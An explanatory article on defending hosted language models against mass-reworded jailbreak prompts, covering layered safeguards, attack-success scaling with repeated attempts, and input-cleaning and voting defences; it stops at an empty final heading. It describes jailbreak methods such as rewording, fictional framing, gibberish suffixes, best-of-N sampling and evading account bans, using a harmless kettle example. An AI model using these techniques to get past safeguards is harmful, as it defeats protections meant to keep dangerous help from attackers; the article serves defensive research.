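# Defences against mass variation of jailbreak prompts

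## Jailbreaks, variants and the places where a defence can act

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a prompt, such as a question, an instruction or a document. Developers train the models they release to refuse some requests, such as those for help with building weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to give help its developer has trained or set it to refuse. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that a team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had jailbroken every model it had tried.

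When one wording fails, an attacker can try another, and software can do the rewording. A variant is one of many prompts that make the same underlying request with different wording or formatting. An attempt is one submission of one variant to the defended system. The chance of at least one attempt succeeding grows with the number of attempts, so a safeguard that stops almost every attempt may still fail against an attacker who makes thousands. Defences against mass variation try to deal with whole classes of variants at once, so that rewording a blocked request does little to help the attacker.

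### How a model learns to refuse, and where the gaps come from

After a model has learned language from a large body of text, its developer trains it further on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them. This training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, until similar requests tend to produce a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides such a reply into a stock statement ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale for the refusal.

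*Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) points out that the developer has to choose which requests to include in the training data and how to phrase them, and that any finite dataset leaves other requests unseen. An experiment in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that refusal can closely follow the wording of the training examples. The researchers removed the harmful cues from harmful training requests and kept the innocent remainder, such as an everyday event or a plea for help. Older Llama models, after safety training, refused some of these remainders too, but refused them less often as rephrasing took them further from the training requests. The experiment measured refusals of harmless text, so it bears on jailbreaks only by inference. It is natural to infer that if refusal depends partly on particular words, a harmful request in other words can escape it, and an innocent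 request in the same words can trigger it.

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse the question "How do I descale a kettle?" An attacker could change the spelling and layout ("how do i DE-SCALE a kettel??"). A change of phrasing keeps the meaning but replaces most of the words, as in "What gets limescale out of a kettle?" A change of framing puts the request inside another task, as in "Write a scene in which a hotel manager teaches a new porter to descale a kettle." This last prompt asks for fiction, but a good reply would contain the forbidden instructions. Simple text cleaning can undo the odd spelling but not the change of framing.

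Attackers can combine such changes, which multiplies the number of variants. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, assembled 67 elementary techniques, most of them from public sources, and counted more than 100 million valid combinations. Developers patch the exact prompts that circulate online, so Timm and colleagues expect verbatim copies to work less well. But the mechanism behind a prompt still works after the patch, and attackers can reword the prompt to use it again. A list of known jailbreaks therefore protects against very little of what a determined attacker can send.

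Broader training narrows the gaps. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests on a fixed set of attack prompts, half of them from an automated attacker kept out of the training data. With the other safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the high-risk biology prompts and 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 5.8% and 59.0%. The comparison favours the newer model because the attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier ones. GPT-6 Astra still failed to refuse about one cybersecurity prompt in twelve, which is one reason providers do not rely on training alone.

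### One request on its way through a hosted system

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers. The user sends a prompt through a website, an app or a programming interface and receives text back, without access to the weights. The provider can therefore intervene at several points. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) lists input prompts, internal computations and outputs among the things a developer can monitor, and uses the term "defence-in-depth" for layering safeguards because each has limitations.

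A defence can first act on the forbidden kettle question before it reaches the model. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that runs a classifier on every incoming request, rejects the harmful ones at once and logs the incident. Other defences at this point clean up or perturb the prompt, or work out the plain request behind it and judge that instead. Blocking a request here takes little compute, since the main model never has to write a reply. But the defence can examine only the prompt, and *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) calls the range of possible attack phrasings "effectively unbounded".

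If the prompt gets through, the model processes it and may refuse, as it was trained to. The provider can also attach a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it produces each piece of text). OpenAI uses such probes, which it calls "activation classifiers", for higher-risk uses of GPT-6 Astra. When a probe detects signs that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the reply while a separate check examines it, then either blocks the reply or resumes sending it.

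A defence can also check the reply, either finished or partly written. Many variants of a prompt lead to similar replies. However the kettle question is asked, a useful answer will probably mention vinegar or citric acid. In the experiments of *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an output filter let nothing through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence eventually failed. The filter's task was easy, though, because the attacks aimed to extract known secrets and it only had to search the reply for a fixed list of them. Nobody can write such a list for harmful advice. A reply may also look innocent until someone reads it with the prompt, which is why Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that judges the two together.

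In practice the stages overlap. OpenAI scans conversations with a cascade, in which a fast classifier checks all traffic and passes only conversations that touch on biology or cybersecurity to a second model that uses more compute. The second model reasons about where the reply falls in OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For biology, the company trains the main model's refusals separately from these classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. If they tended to fail together, the second layer would add little.

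The last place a defence can act is across the provider's traffic as a whole. A filter that checks each exchange separately can't detect that someone has reworded the kettle question a thousand times, but the provider's records can show the pattern. OpenAI reviews accounts more closely when they cross certain risk thresholds, and may then add monitoring, restrict what the account can do, or suspend it. It also makes the model refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts it rates as higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Traffic can also supply training data. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues adds newly caught jailbreaks to the training data for both its model and its classifiers, and updates them every 24 hours.

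### What the attacker sees, and what limits them

*Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a test of a filter named Jev, sorts requests by four outcomes: input blocked, model refused, output blocked, or answered. For the attacker, the first three all amount to a block. An outsider usually learns little from a failed attempt beyond the fact that it failed. OpenAI, however, told outside testers which stage of its safeguards had made each blocking decision, and it notes that this feedback goes beyond what ordinary access to the product allows.

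According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when a classifier blocks a cybersecurity request to Claude Fable 5, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older, less capable model. Even when an attacker gets an answer, the attack may fail because the reply is too vague to use or addresses a different question from the one that mattered.

An attacker has to pay for queries and perhaps for the software that writes the variants, spend time, obtain accounts, and risk detection. These constraints interact, since rapid attempts from one account attract attention, and replacing a banned account takes time and money, especially where the provider checks identities.

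Clymer and colleagues propose converting most of this into time. In their scheme, a red team, people the developer pays to attack its system, tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests. This produces a curve relating the hours each member has spent to the number of requests fulfilled. Constant bans would make the results erratic, so the developer leaves the red team's accounts active during the test and adds the time members would have lost to bans, which is estimated in a separate exercise. The curve then goes into a model of how long a novice with less than $30,000 would keep trying.

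Davies also measured how long it took to break models, while calling time a rough metric. The institute's team needed about 10 minutes to break one model, using a public attack it already knew, and more than seven hours to break another released six months later. Davies attributes such gains mainly to deliberate investment in classifiers and robustness training, and found that more capable models were only slightly harder to break. Timm and colleagues found that the cost of breaking leading models still varied more than a hundredfold between companies.

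### Two kinds of error and a limited aim

A defence can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a legitimate request that the defence blocks, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate requests or conversations that it blocks. A false negative is a harmful request that the defence lets through. Making a filter stricter reduces false negatives but adds false positives, unless the filter also gets better at distinguishing harmful requests from legitimate ones.

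In an outside test of OpenAI's biology safeguards, the safeguarded GPT-6 Astra had fewer false negatives than GPT-5.6 Sol but more false positives. OpenAI reports that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio had marked for refusal, against 66.2% for Sol. The share of benign requests that the system allowed fell from 99% with Sol to 95.3% with Astra.

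Anthropic deliberately accepts some false positives by setting its classifiers to fire on a band of requests that are probably benign. With this "safety margin", a harmful request has to look clearly safe to get through. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company later redrew the boundary to allow more ordinary health and educational questions.

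A false-negative rate measured on a fixed set of prompts can mislead when variants are easy to produce. It gives the share of those prompts that get through, but an attacker can discard every failure and keep looking for ones that get through. Anthropic considers it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks and aims to make them hard to produce. OpenAI likewise expects that some universal jailbreaks, which work for most harmful requests in a domain, will exist for any model built on deep learning, and wants finding one to take considerable time and effort.

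Defences against mass variation aim to make further variants of little use to attackers. If they work, the fiftieth rewording of a blocked request fails for the same reason as the first. A variant that succeeds should open up only a narrow range of help and should stop working soon after the provider notices it. This aim is much weaker than making the model unbreakable, and whether it is enough depends on the harm. For biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about any single reply that slips past one layer, because it hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps and would meet refusals, blocks and bans along the way. This argument is much less reassuring when an attacker needs only one good answer.

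### Open-weight models

Most of these defences rely on a provider between the user and the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model without a provider. The user then controls every stage that the kettle question passed through. Nobody else can require an input filter, read the logs or close the account, and a later patch does not reach copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also change the weights by training the model not to refuse.

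Davies saw much less progress on open-weight models than on hosted ones, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes fundamental limits to how thoroughly anyone can safeguard and monitor them. However, the defences available depend on who runs the model. A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can use the same filters and account checks as any other provider, though these apply only to people who use that service.

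For everyone else, protection has to be in the weights. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested filtering dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Combining this with circuit-breaking, a training method that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful content, made the models more resistant to attacks that supply examples in the prompt and to attacks on their internal activations. It improved resistance to weight tampering only slightly at best.

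## How an attacker's success grows with the number of attempts

Researchers usually measure a system's resistance to repeated attempts with ASR@N, the attack success rate at N attempts. This is the share of harmful requests in a test set for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. If a test has 200 requests and 30 of them get an answer within 50 attempts, ASR@50 is 15%. A request that succeeds once in 50 attempts counts as much as one that succeeds every time, which is appropriate when an attacker needs only one answer. *The Great Pretender* (2026) also measures an attack's reliability by counting a request only if every attempt at it succeeds.

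*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2025; first circulated in 2024) found that success against leading models of the time kept rising along a regular curve as the number of altered versions tried for each prompt increased to 10,000. Researchers have since tried to explain the curve's shape and to predict it from much smaller tests.

### Independent attempts at a fixed probability

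Suppose that every attempt at a request succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened on earlier attempts. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and N attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

and the attacker needs 1/p attempts on average to get the first success.

If a safeguard stops 99% of attempts, each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.01. The attacker needs 100 attempts on average and has an even chance of success by the 69th. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) puts the chance at about 60% after 90 attempts. After 392 attempts, it is 98%.

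When p is small, (1 − p)^N is close to e^(−pN), so the attacker's chance of success depends almost entirely on the product of p and N. An attacker has about the same chance after 1,000 attempts against a safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts as after 100 attempts against one that stops 99%.

### When some requests are harder than others

Real test sets contain some requests that often get through and others that almost never do, but the average success rate for a single attempt (ASR@1) doesn't show this variation. Suppose one system lets through 10% of attempts at every request, while another always answers a tenth of the requests and never answers the rest. Both have an ASR@1 of 10%. After 100 attempts per request, an attacker has answers to almost all the requests from the first system, but to only a tenth of them from the second.

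In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) found a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models from 2023 when they varied the settings that control how randomly a model picks its words. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% at all but the most random settings, but the success rate over 49 responses climbed as randomness increased. The extra randomness lowered the chance of success per response for many requests but raised it from practically zero to slightly above zero for others, and even a small chance per response adds up over dozens of attempts.

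The mix of requests also explains the shape of the curve. For any one request, the chance that every attempt has failed shrinks exponentially as N grows. Averaged over a test set, that chance often shrinks much more slowly, as a power law proportional to N^(−b) for some constant b. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that this happens, under mild conditions, when the density of requests near p = 0 behaves like p^(b−1). The average falls slowly because the hardest requests account for most of the remaining failures when N is large. Their data, from 2024 models, include one exception that fits this explanation. Every request put to Llama 3 8B succeeded within the testing budget, so there were no extremely hard requests to slow the average, and failure fell faster than any power law.

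### The Beta model

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) turned this idea into a forecasting method. It treats each request's p as a draw from a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α concentrates requests near zero, and a large β makes high values of p rare. The mean, α/(α + β), equals ASR@1.

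Averaging (1 − p)^N over this distribution gives the share of requests that survive N attempts:

1 − ASR@N = [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · [Γ(β+N)/Γ(α+β+N)]

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole. As N grows, the second ratio approaches N^(−α), which leaves

ASR@N ≈ 1 − [Γ(α+β)/Γ(β)] · N^(−α)

Ten times as many attempts therefore multiply the surviving share by 10^(−α), so a larger α means that the attacker gains ground faster. (One passage of the paper has this the other way round, but the formula is clear.)

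Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. The mean is then 0.4/4.4, so about 9% of single attempts succeed. For 100 attempts, Γ(4.4)/Γ(4) is about 1.69 and 100^(−0.4) is about 0.158. Their product gives a surviving share of 27%, so the ASR@100 is 73%. The same calculation for 1,000 attempts gives an ASR of 89%. The table uses the exact expression, which gives a slightly higher ASR@100, and also shows two other cases.

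| Attempts per request | Every request at p = 9.1% | Beta model (α = 0.4, β = 4) | Same model, every p cut tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 61% | 41% | 8% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 74% | 40% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 89% | 74% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | 96% | 89% |

The two middle columns differ because of the hard requests. In the Beta example, about 30% of requests have a p below 1 in 100, and about 12% have a p below 1 in 1,000. Halving the surviving share takes 5.7 times as many attempts, so an attacker needs roughly 1,200 attempts per request to reach 90% and 6,600 to reach 95%. The average number of attempts per request is useful when p is fixed, but not here. It is infinite whenever α is 1 or less, because requests with p near zero dominate the average of 1/p.

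### Forecasting from a small test

To fit the model, a tester makes n attempts at each request and counts the successes. Feng and colleagues then find the α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable, which allows for uncertainty about each request's true p. If they instead divided successes by attempts and put the result into the fixed-probability formula, a request that failed 100 times out of 100 would get a p of zero and be forecast never to succeed, although its real p might be 1 in 200.

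Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) had already used much the same fit in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. It predicted better than the common method of fitting a straight line to the success rates on logarithmic axes. They also advise testers to use more of their attempts on requests that have not yet succeeded, because success at large N depends almost entirely on them.

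The version that worked best for Feng and colleagues takes only α from the fit and starts from the success rate the tester has already measured:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) · (n/N)^α

The test of the Beta forecast covered 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, drawn from three kinds of automated attack, two target models (GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B) and two automated judges. Each combination was run 10,000 times per request to establish the true curve, and ASR@1000 was then predicted from a sample of 100. The predictions missed by 1.66 percentage points on average, against 12.04 for the shortcut. In one case where the true figure was 92.6%, the shortcut gave 77.2% and the Beta forecast 89.4%.

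Feng and colleagues also used the method in reverse, to predict how many attempts per request an attacker would need to reach a 95% success rate. For three combinations, they predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. A developer could report such a figure alongside ASR@1, which doesn't show how fast success rises with more attempts.

### Where the forecast can go wrong

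The Beta distribution is convenient, but real requests may not follow it. Nine of the 12 combinations passed statistical checks of the fit. The other three had too many requests that almost always or almost never got through, though their forecasts were still fairly accurate.

Under the Beta model, every request has some chance of success, so ASR@N always climbs towards 100% as attempts increase. Feng and colleagues offer an extension in which a fraction π of requests has a p of exactly zero, so ASR@N levels off at 1 − π. If a fifth of requests were unbreakable, for example, the attacker's success rate would never exceed 80%. But with only 100 attempts per request, a tester can hardly distinguish an unbreakable request from one that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts.

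*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the power law. Its model, borrowed from the physics of glass, gives each request a barrier that an attempt must cross. The barriers vary between requests roughly along a bell curve. This produces fewer extremely hard requests than a Beta distribution does, so the exponent rises with the number of attempts. In an experiment with 400 requests, the measured exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Biroli then fitted both models to data from up to 100 variants per request and forecast the share of requests that would survive up to 10,000. On two small Qwen models, Biroli's forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and the Beta model's by a factor of 1.7 to 2.

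If Biroli is right, the Beta model underestimates the attacker's success at very large N. The errors that Feng and colleagues report are consistent with this, since their forecasts of ASR@N were too low more often than too high. But Biroli tested only models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and mostly by adding random noise to the numerical form of the prompt inside the model, which is quite different from rewording a request to a commercial service. The Beta model has broader evidence behind it for forecasts within about ten times the tested number of attempts, but its fixed exponent looks doubtful for forecasts at a hundred times that number.

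Small test sets also distort the curve at high numbers of attempts. Once an attack has succeeded on nearly every request, the curve reflects only the hardest one left, and the failure rate falls exponentially. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that some attacks shift the growth in success from polynomial to exponential. Biroli suspects this pattern comes from the size of the test set.

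All these forecasts assume that attempts do not build on one another. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attackers who revise each prompt based on the last reply. For such an attacker, p can rise from one attempt to the next, so a curve fitted to random variants may understate the danger. ASR@N also treats each request as a separate search, so it does not measure what an attacker gains from a universal jailbreak.

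The judge that decides whether a reply counts as a success can also make errors, which accumulate with N just as successes do. If a judge had an independent 1% chance of marking each failed reply as a success, it would count 63% of requests as broken after 100 attempts even if none had succeeded. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests, unaltered, to a Llama 2 model from 2023, 100 times each. A check that looked only for stock refusal phrases counted all 50 as broken, while a judging model that scored the content of the replies counted 25, up from none with a single attempt per request.

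A provider may worry less about one persistent attacker than about the first failure among millions of ordinary exchanges. To predict such failures, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates p for each query in a test set and extrapolates from the highest values. It suggests that developers could draw the test queries from past usage and update the forecast while the model is in use.

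### Why attacks can change places

An attack that does best on a single attempt may fall behind over many attempts. Feng and colleagues tested two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, one that made random small edits to the prompt and one that used a specially trained model. Their fitted values imply that the random edits succeed on about 15% of single attempts and the trained attack on 27%. By 15 attempts per request, the random edits had the higher success rate, and at 1,000 they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for the trained attack.

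The trained attack worked often on some requests and almost never on many others, so its α was low, at 0.16. The random edits seldom worked on any one attempt, but they had fewer requests on which they almost never worked, and their α was 0.37. Success at one attempt depends on the average p, while success at a thousand depends on how many requests have a p near zero. A developer who tested each attack once per request would therefore have ranked the trained attack first, even though the random edits succeed on more requests over many attempts.

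Comparisons are also misleading when the attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and its rival 31%. The higher-scoring method got 392 tries at each request, while its rival got one. If the chance of success per try, p, is 1% or more, at least one of 392 tries will almost certainly succeed, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better. Nguyen and colleagues changed how many responses two attacks could collect and how one of them organised its search, and the attack that had led by 32 points ended up 50 points behind.

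A developer who wants to know whether a new filter helps against mass variation needs to compare attack success rates with and without it at the same number of attempts, using a number that a real attacker could make.

### Lowering the return on further attempts

Under these formulas, a defender can reduce the attacker's success by lowering p, making many variants share one verdict so that they count as few chances, or stopping the attacker early.

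Cutting every p tenfold in the worked example reduces ASR@1 from 9% to 0.9%. In the table, the last column repeats the Beta column one row further down, so a thousand attempts now succeed about as often as a hundred did before. This does not depend on the Beta distribution. It follows from the product pN, provided that p is small for the requests that have not yet succeeded. Feng and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a stream of prompts of which only a fraction are harmful.

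Lowering p therefore raises the attacker's workload in proportion and no further. How much protection that buys depends on what each attempt costs.

In practice, few improvements lower every request's p equally. Suppose further training lowers p for the easiest requests from 50% to 5%. ASR@1 falls sharply, but all of those requests will still succeed within a few hundred attempts. Biroli finds that, for a given average barrier, a wide spread makes a model weaker at small N but stronger at large N, because a few requests have barriers that are hard to cross by repeated sampling. A defender could therefore concentrate on the most harmful requests and accept that some milder ones will get through.

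N attempts give an attacker N separate chances only if their outcomes can differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that a success rate over N attempts means little unless the attempts are genuinely different. A defender can therefore reduce the number of separate chances by giving many variants the same verdict.

Suppose a filter sorts 1,000 variants of a request into 20 groups and gives every variant in a group the same verdict, with an independent 1% chance of wrongly passing each group. An attacker who tries every variant then has a 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, chance of getting past the filter. If the filter judged all 1,000 variants independently, the attacker's success would be practically certain. A single attempt has a 1% chance in both cases, so a test that tried each request once would show no benefit from grouping. A filter can produce shared verdicts by judging the underlying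 request instead of its wording, or by voting over altered copies of a prompt.

If a shared verdict is wrong, it lets through the whole group, and the attacker can keep using the gap until someone closes it. If the filter always gives a prompt the same verdict but the model behind it answers with some randomness, an attacker whose prompt has passed the filter can resubmit it and get a fresh chance each time. In the Llama 2 experiment, that randomness was enough for half the requests to eventually succeed without any rewording.

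**Stopping the attacker early.** The provider can also limit N by suspending or banning accounts. Suppose that after each failed attempt the provider blocks the attacker with probability d. Let S be the chance that the attacker succeeds before a block. Either the current attempt succeeds, with probability p, or it fails without a block, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and the attacker is back where they started:

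S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d) · S

Solving for S gives

S = p / [p + (1 − p)d]

With p = 0.01 and d = 0.05, the attacker's chance of success, S, is about 17%. S depends on how p compares with d. If p falls to 0.001 while d stays at 0.05, S drops to 2%, and if the two are equal, S is about 50%. Without blocking, an attacker who kept trying would eventually succeed.

The calculation covers one account. An attacker who can replace blocked accounts still needs 100 attempts on average at p = 0.01, but will lose about five accounts in the process. With ten accounts, the chance of success rises back to 84%. How much blocking helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open a new account and whether the provider can recognise the same attacker across accounts.

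In the hypothetical deployment described by Clymer and colleagues, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and in egregious cases to human review and a report to the authorities. When the developer estimates how much time an attacker loses to these bans, experts account for illegal methods that the testers cannot try. Legitimate users can also be banned. At d = 0.05, a user whose harmless requests trip the filter ten times has a 40% chance of losing the account.

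Early stopping does little against requests that succeed within a few attempts. In the Beta example with d = 0.05, an attacker who used a fresh account for each request would still get answers to about 44% of them before the first block. If the defender also cut every p tenfold, that share would fall to about 13%. With the same tenfold cut but no blocking, the attacker would get answers to 74% of requests after 1,000 attempts.

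## Cleaning up the prompt and voting over altered copies

An input transformation is a defence that rewrites or perturbs a prompt before the model answers it. The mildest transformations only clean up the characters. Stronger ones reword the whole prompt, or make several altered copies and take a vote over the model's replies. If many variants of a jailbreak become the same text or get the same verdict, the attacker has fewer separate chances to succeed.

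### Tidying characters and spacing

Unicode gives each character a number, and two strings that look the same on screen can contain different numbers. For example, the "é" in "café" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent. Software that compares the two strings directly will treat them as different words. Normalisation converts such variants to one standard form.

*Data interference* (2025) explains that Unicode recognises two kinds of equivalence. Canonically equivalent characters, such as the two versions of "é", should always look and behave alike. Compatibility equivalence is looser and covers characters that share an abstract meaning but differ in appearance or behaviour, such as ordinary letters and the extra-wide ones used in East Asian typesetting. Of the four standard normal forms, NFC and NFD unify only canonical equivalents, while NFKC and NFKD also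 unify compatibility equivalents. The Unicode Consortium suggests NFKC and NFKD for loose matching.

None of the four Unicode normalization forms turns a Cyrillic "а" into the look-alike Latin "a", because Unicode treats them as different letters, so a cleaner needs a separate table for look-alikes. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, starts with such a table, then simplifies quotation marks and dashes, strips accents, deletes invisible formatting characters and collapses repeated spaces. A defence can add case folding, which removes the difference between capital and small letters, and spelling repair. Here is what each step does to the question "How do I descale a kettle?"

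| Change to the question | Step that undoes it |
|---|---|
| "HOW do I deSCALE a kettle?" | Case folding |
| Extra spaces and line breaks between words | Collapsing whitespace |
| Extra-wide letters | NFKC or NFKD |
| An invisible character inside "kettle" | Deleting formatting characters |
| A Cyrillic letter inside "kettle" | Look-alike table |
| "How do I descail a kettel?" | Spelling repair |
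| "What gets limescale out of a kettle?" | None |
| A request for a scene in which a hotel manager teaches a porter to descale a kettle | None |

The question has 20 letters, so it can be capitalised in more than a million ways. Case folding reduces them all to one, but it does nothing about the last two rows.

*Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested this kind of cleaning, again on detectors of AI-written text. Invisible characters made one detector wrongly flag 98.5% of human-written texts as AI-written. Cleaning brought that figure back to 1% and restored 97% of the altered documents exactly. When an attack had also swapped words, cleaning restored only part of the detectors' accuracy. Cleaning should also restore text for jailbreak filters, since it doesn't depend on what the filter detects, but the experiment did not test jailbreaks.

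Cleaning can also destroy information. NFKC turns "2⁵" into "25", and stripping accents damages a question about French spelling. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes software for scanned books that cleans the text only lightly, without changing what a reader sees. It applies heavier normalisation only to check whether two passages match, and never stores the result or shows it to users. A jailbreak filter could likewise judge a heavily normalised copy while the model answers the original. That would protect the filter, but the model would still receive the odd characters.

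### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

A paraphrasing defence has another language model rewrite the whole prompt. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) tested this against an automated attack that added a gibberish ending to a harmful request. ChatGPT paraphrased each prompt, and the paraphrase went to one of three small models of the time.

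On Vicuna, paraphrasing cut the attack's success rate from 79% to 5%, the same rate as for harmful requests with no attack. On Guanaco, the rate fell from 96% to 33%, close to the 31% without an attack. On Alpaca, it fell only from 96% to 88%, because Alpaca answered 95% of harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing removed the gibberish but left the harmful request, so the result depended on how often the model refused such requests. Alpaca's small improvement came from cases in which ChatGPT refused to paraphrase the request.

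Retokenisation is a gentler way to disrupt the prompt. A model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually splits a given word the same way each time. Jain and colleagues randomly skipped some of the steps that join small pieces into larger tokens, so "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing". The text stays the same, but an attack that relies on a particular sequence of tokens may stop working.

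Altering a prompt can weaken a model's refusals as well as an attack. Skipping 40% of the joining steps cut the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the rate for plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Jain and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to refuse requests split in the usual way and were worse at refusing the same words split differently.

### Voting over several copies

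A single random alteration may miss the part of the prompt that makes an attack work. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, borrowed a remedy from image recognition called randomised smoothing, which makes many noisy copies of an input and combines the results. SmoothLLM works as follows:

1. The software copies the prompt several times and randomly changes a set percentage of the characters in each copy. "How do I descale a kettle?" might become "How dL I descale a kZttle?"
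2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which can be a list of stock phrases or another model, marks each reply as a jailbreak or not.
4. The software takes the majority verdict and returns a randomly chosen reply that agrees with it.

In the original tests, gibberish endings succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. SmoothLLM cut both rates below 1% when it used more than six copies and replaced characters at random. Even with two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the rates fell to about 14% and 3%. These endings depend on an exact string of characters, so a few changes usually break them but leave the harmful request readable enough for the model to refuse. Against fluent prompts written by another model, SmoothLLM only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4.

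Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, kept the vote but replaced the random damage with rewriting. Their defence, SemanticSmooth, can correct spelling, put verbs in the past tense, substitute synonyms, translate, summarise, paraphrase or reformat the prompt. A small trained network chooses among these changes, and it learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacks and lighter changes for ordinary prompts. Summarising can help with a fluent attack because it may drop the story around the request. If the hotel scene shrinks to "Explain how to descale a kettle", a model trained to refuse that question is more likely to recognise it.

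Two kinds of fluent attack always succeeded against Vicuna without a defence. SemanticSmooth cut their success rates to 20% and 26%, while the character-replacing version of SmoothLLM cut them to 46% and 56%. The network had trained on examples of the first attack but not the second, so it also helped against an attack that was not in its training data. When the attacks could search directly against the defended model, they succeeded 34% and 42% of the time.

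### How much the vote helps

Let α be the probability that the model refuses one altered copy of a jailbreak prompt. If the N copies are independent, the number of refusals follows a binomial distribution. The vote stops the attack when at least half the copies get a refusal, which has probability

Σ C(N, t) · α^t · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

Here C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N.

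Suppose there are five copies and α is 0.7. The chances of exactly three, four and five refusals are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, so the vote stops the attack about 84% of the time. This lowers the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 30% to 16%. But an attacker who makes ten independent attempts still succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.837^10, or about 83%.

| Chance that one copy stops the attack | Chance that a vote of five stops it | Attacker's success in ten attempts, one copy | Attacker's success in ten attempts, vote of five |
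|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 84% | 97% | 83% |
| 90% | 99% | 65% | 8% |

Voting magnifies whatever the single copies tend to do. It is very effective when each copy already stops most attacks, and makes matters worse when each copy stops fewer than half. Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, derived a general condition. To stop an attack with probability at least 1 − ε, it is enough that

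α ≥ 1/2 + √(ln(1/ε) / 2N)

At α = 0.7, this guarantees that 58 copies give a 99% chance of stopping the attack. The bound is conservative, so fewer copies would be enough, but each copy requires another call to the model.

The gain from voting disappears if a prompt's altered copies all succeed or fail together. Suppose that 70% of jailbreak prompts fail in every altered copy and the other 30% succeed in every copy. The average α is still 0.7, but a vote of five stops only as many prompts as a single copy would. Resubmitting a blocked prompt gains the attacker nothing in this case. But ten differently worded prompts could still give the attacker ten separate attempts, with a 97% chance that at least one works.

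Robey and colleagues also offered a mathematical guarantee that assumes a gibberish ending always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. This lets them calculate α from the chance that the random changes hit at least k characters of the ending. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that success rates fall more gradually. On their fitted curve for one attack on Llama 2, the success rate is about 4% after six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They revised the guarantee to allow for attacks that still succeed after k changes. They also warn that the effects of the changes may not be independent when an attack exploits a particular linguistic structure.

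### Erase-and-check

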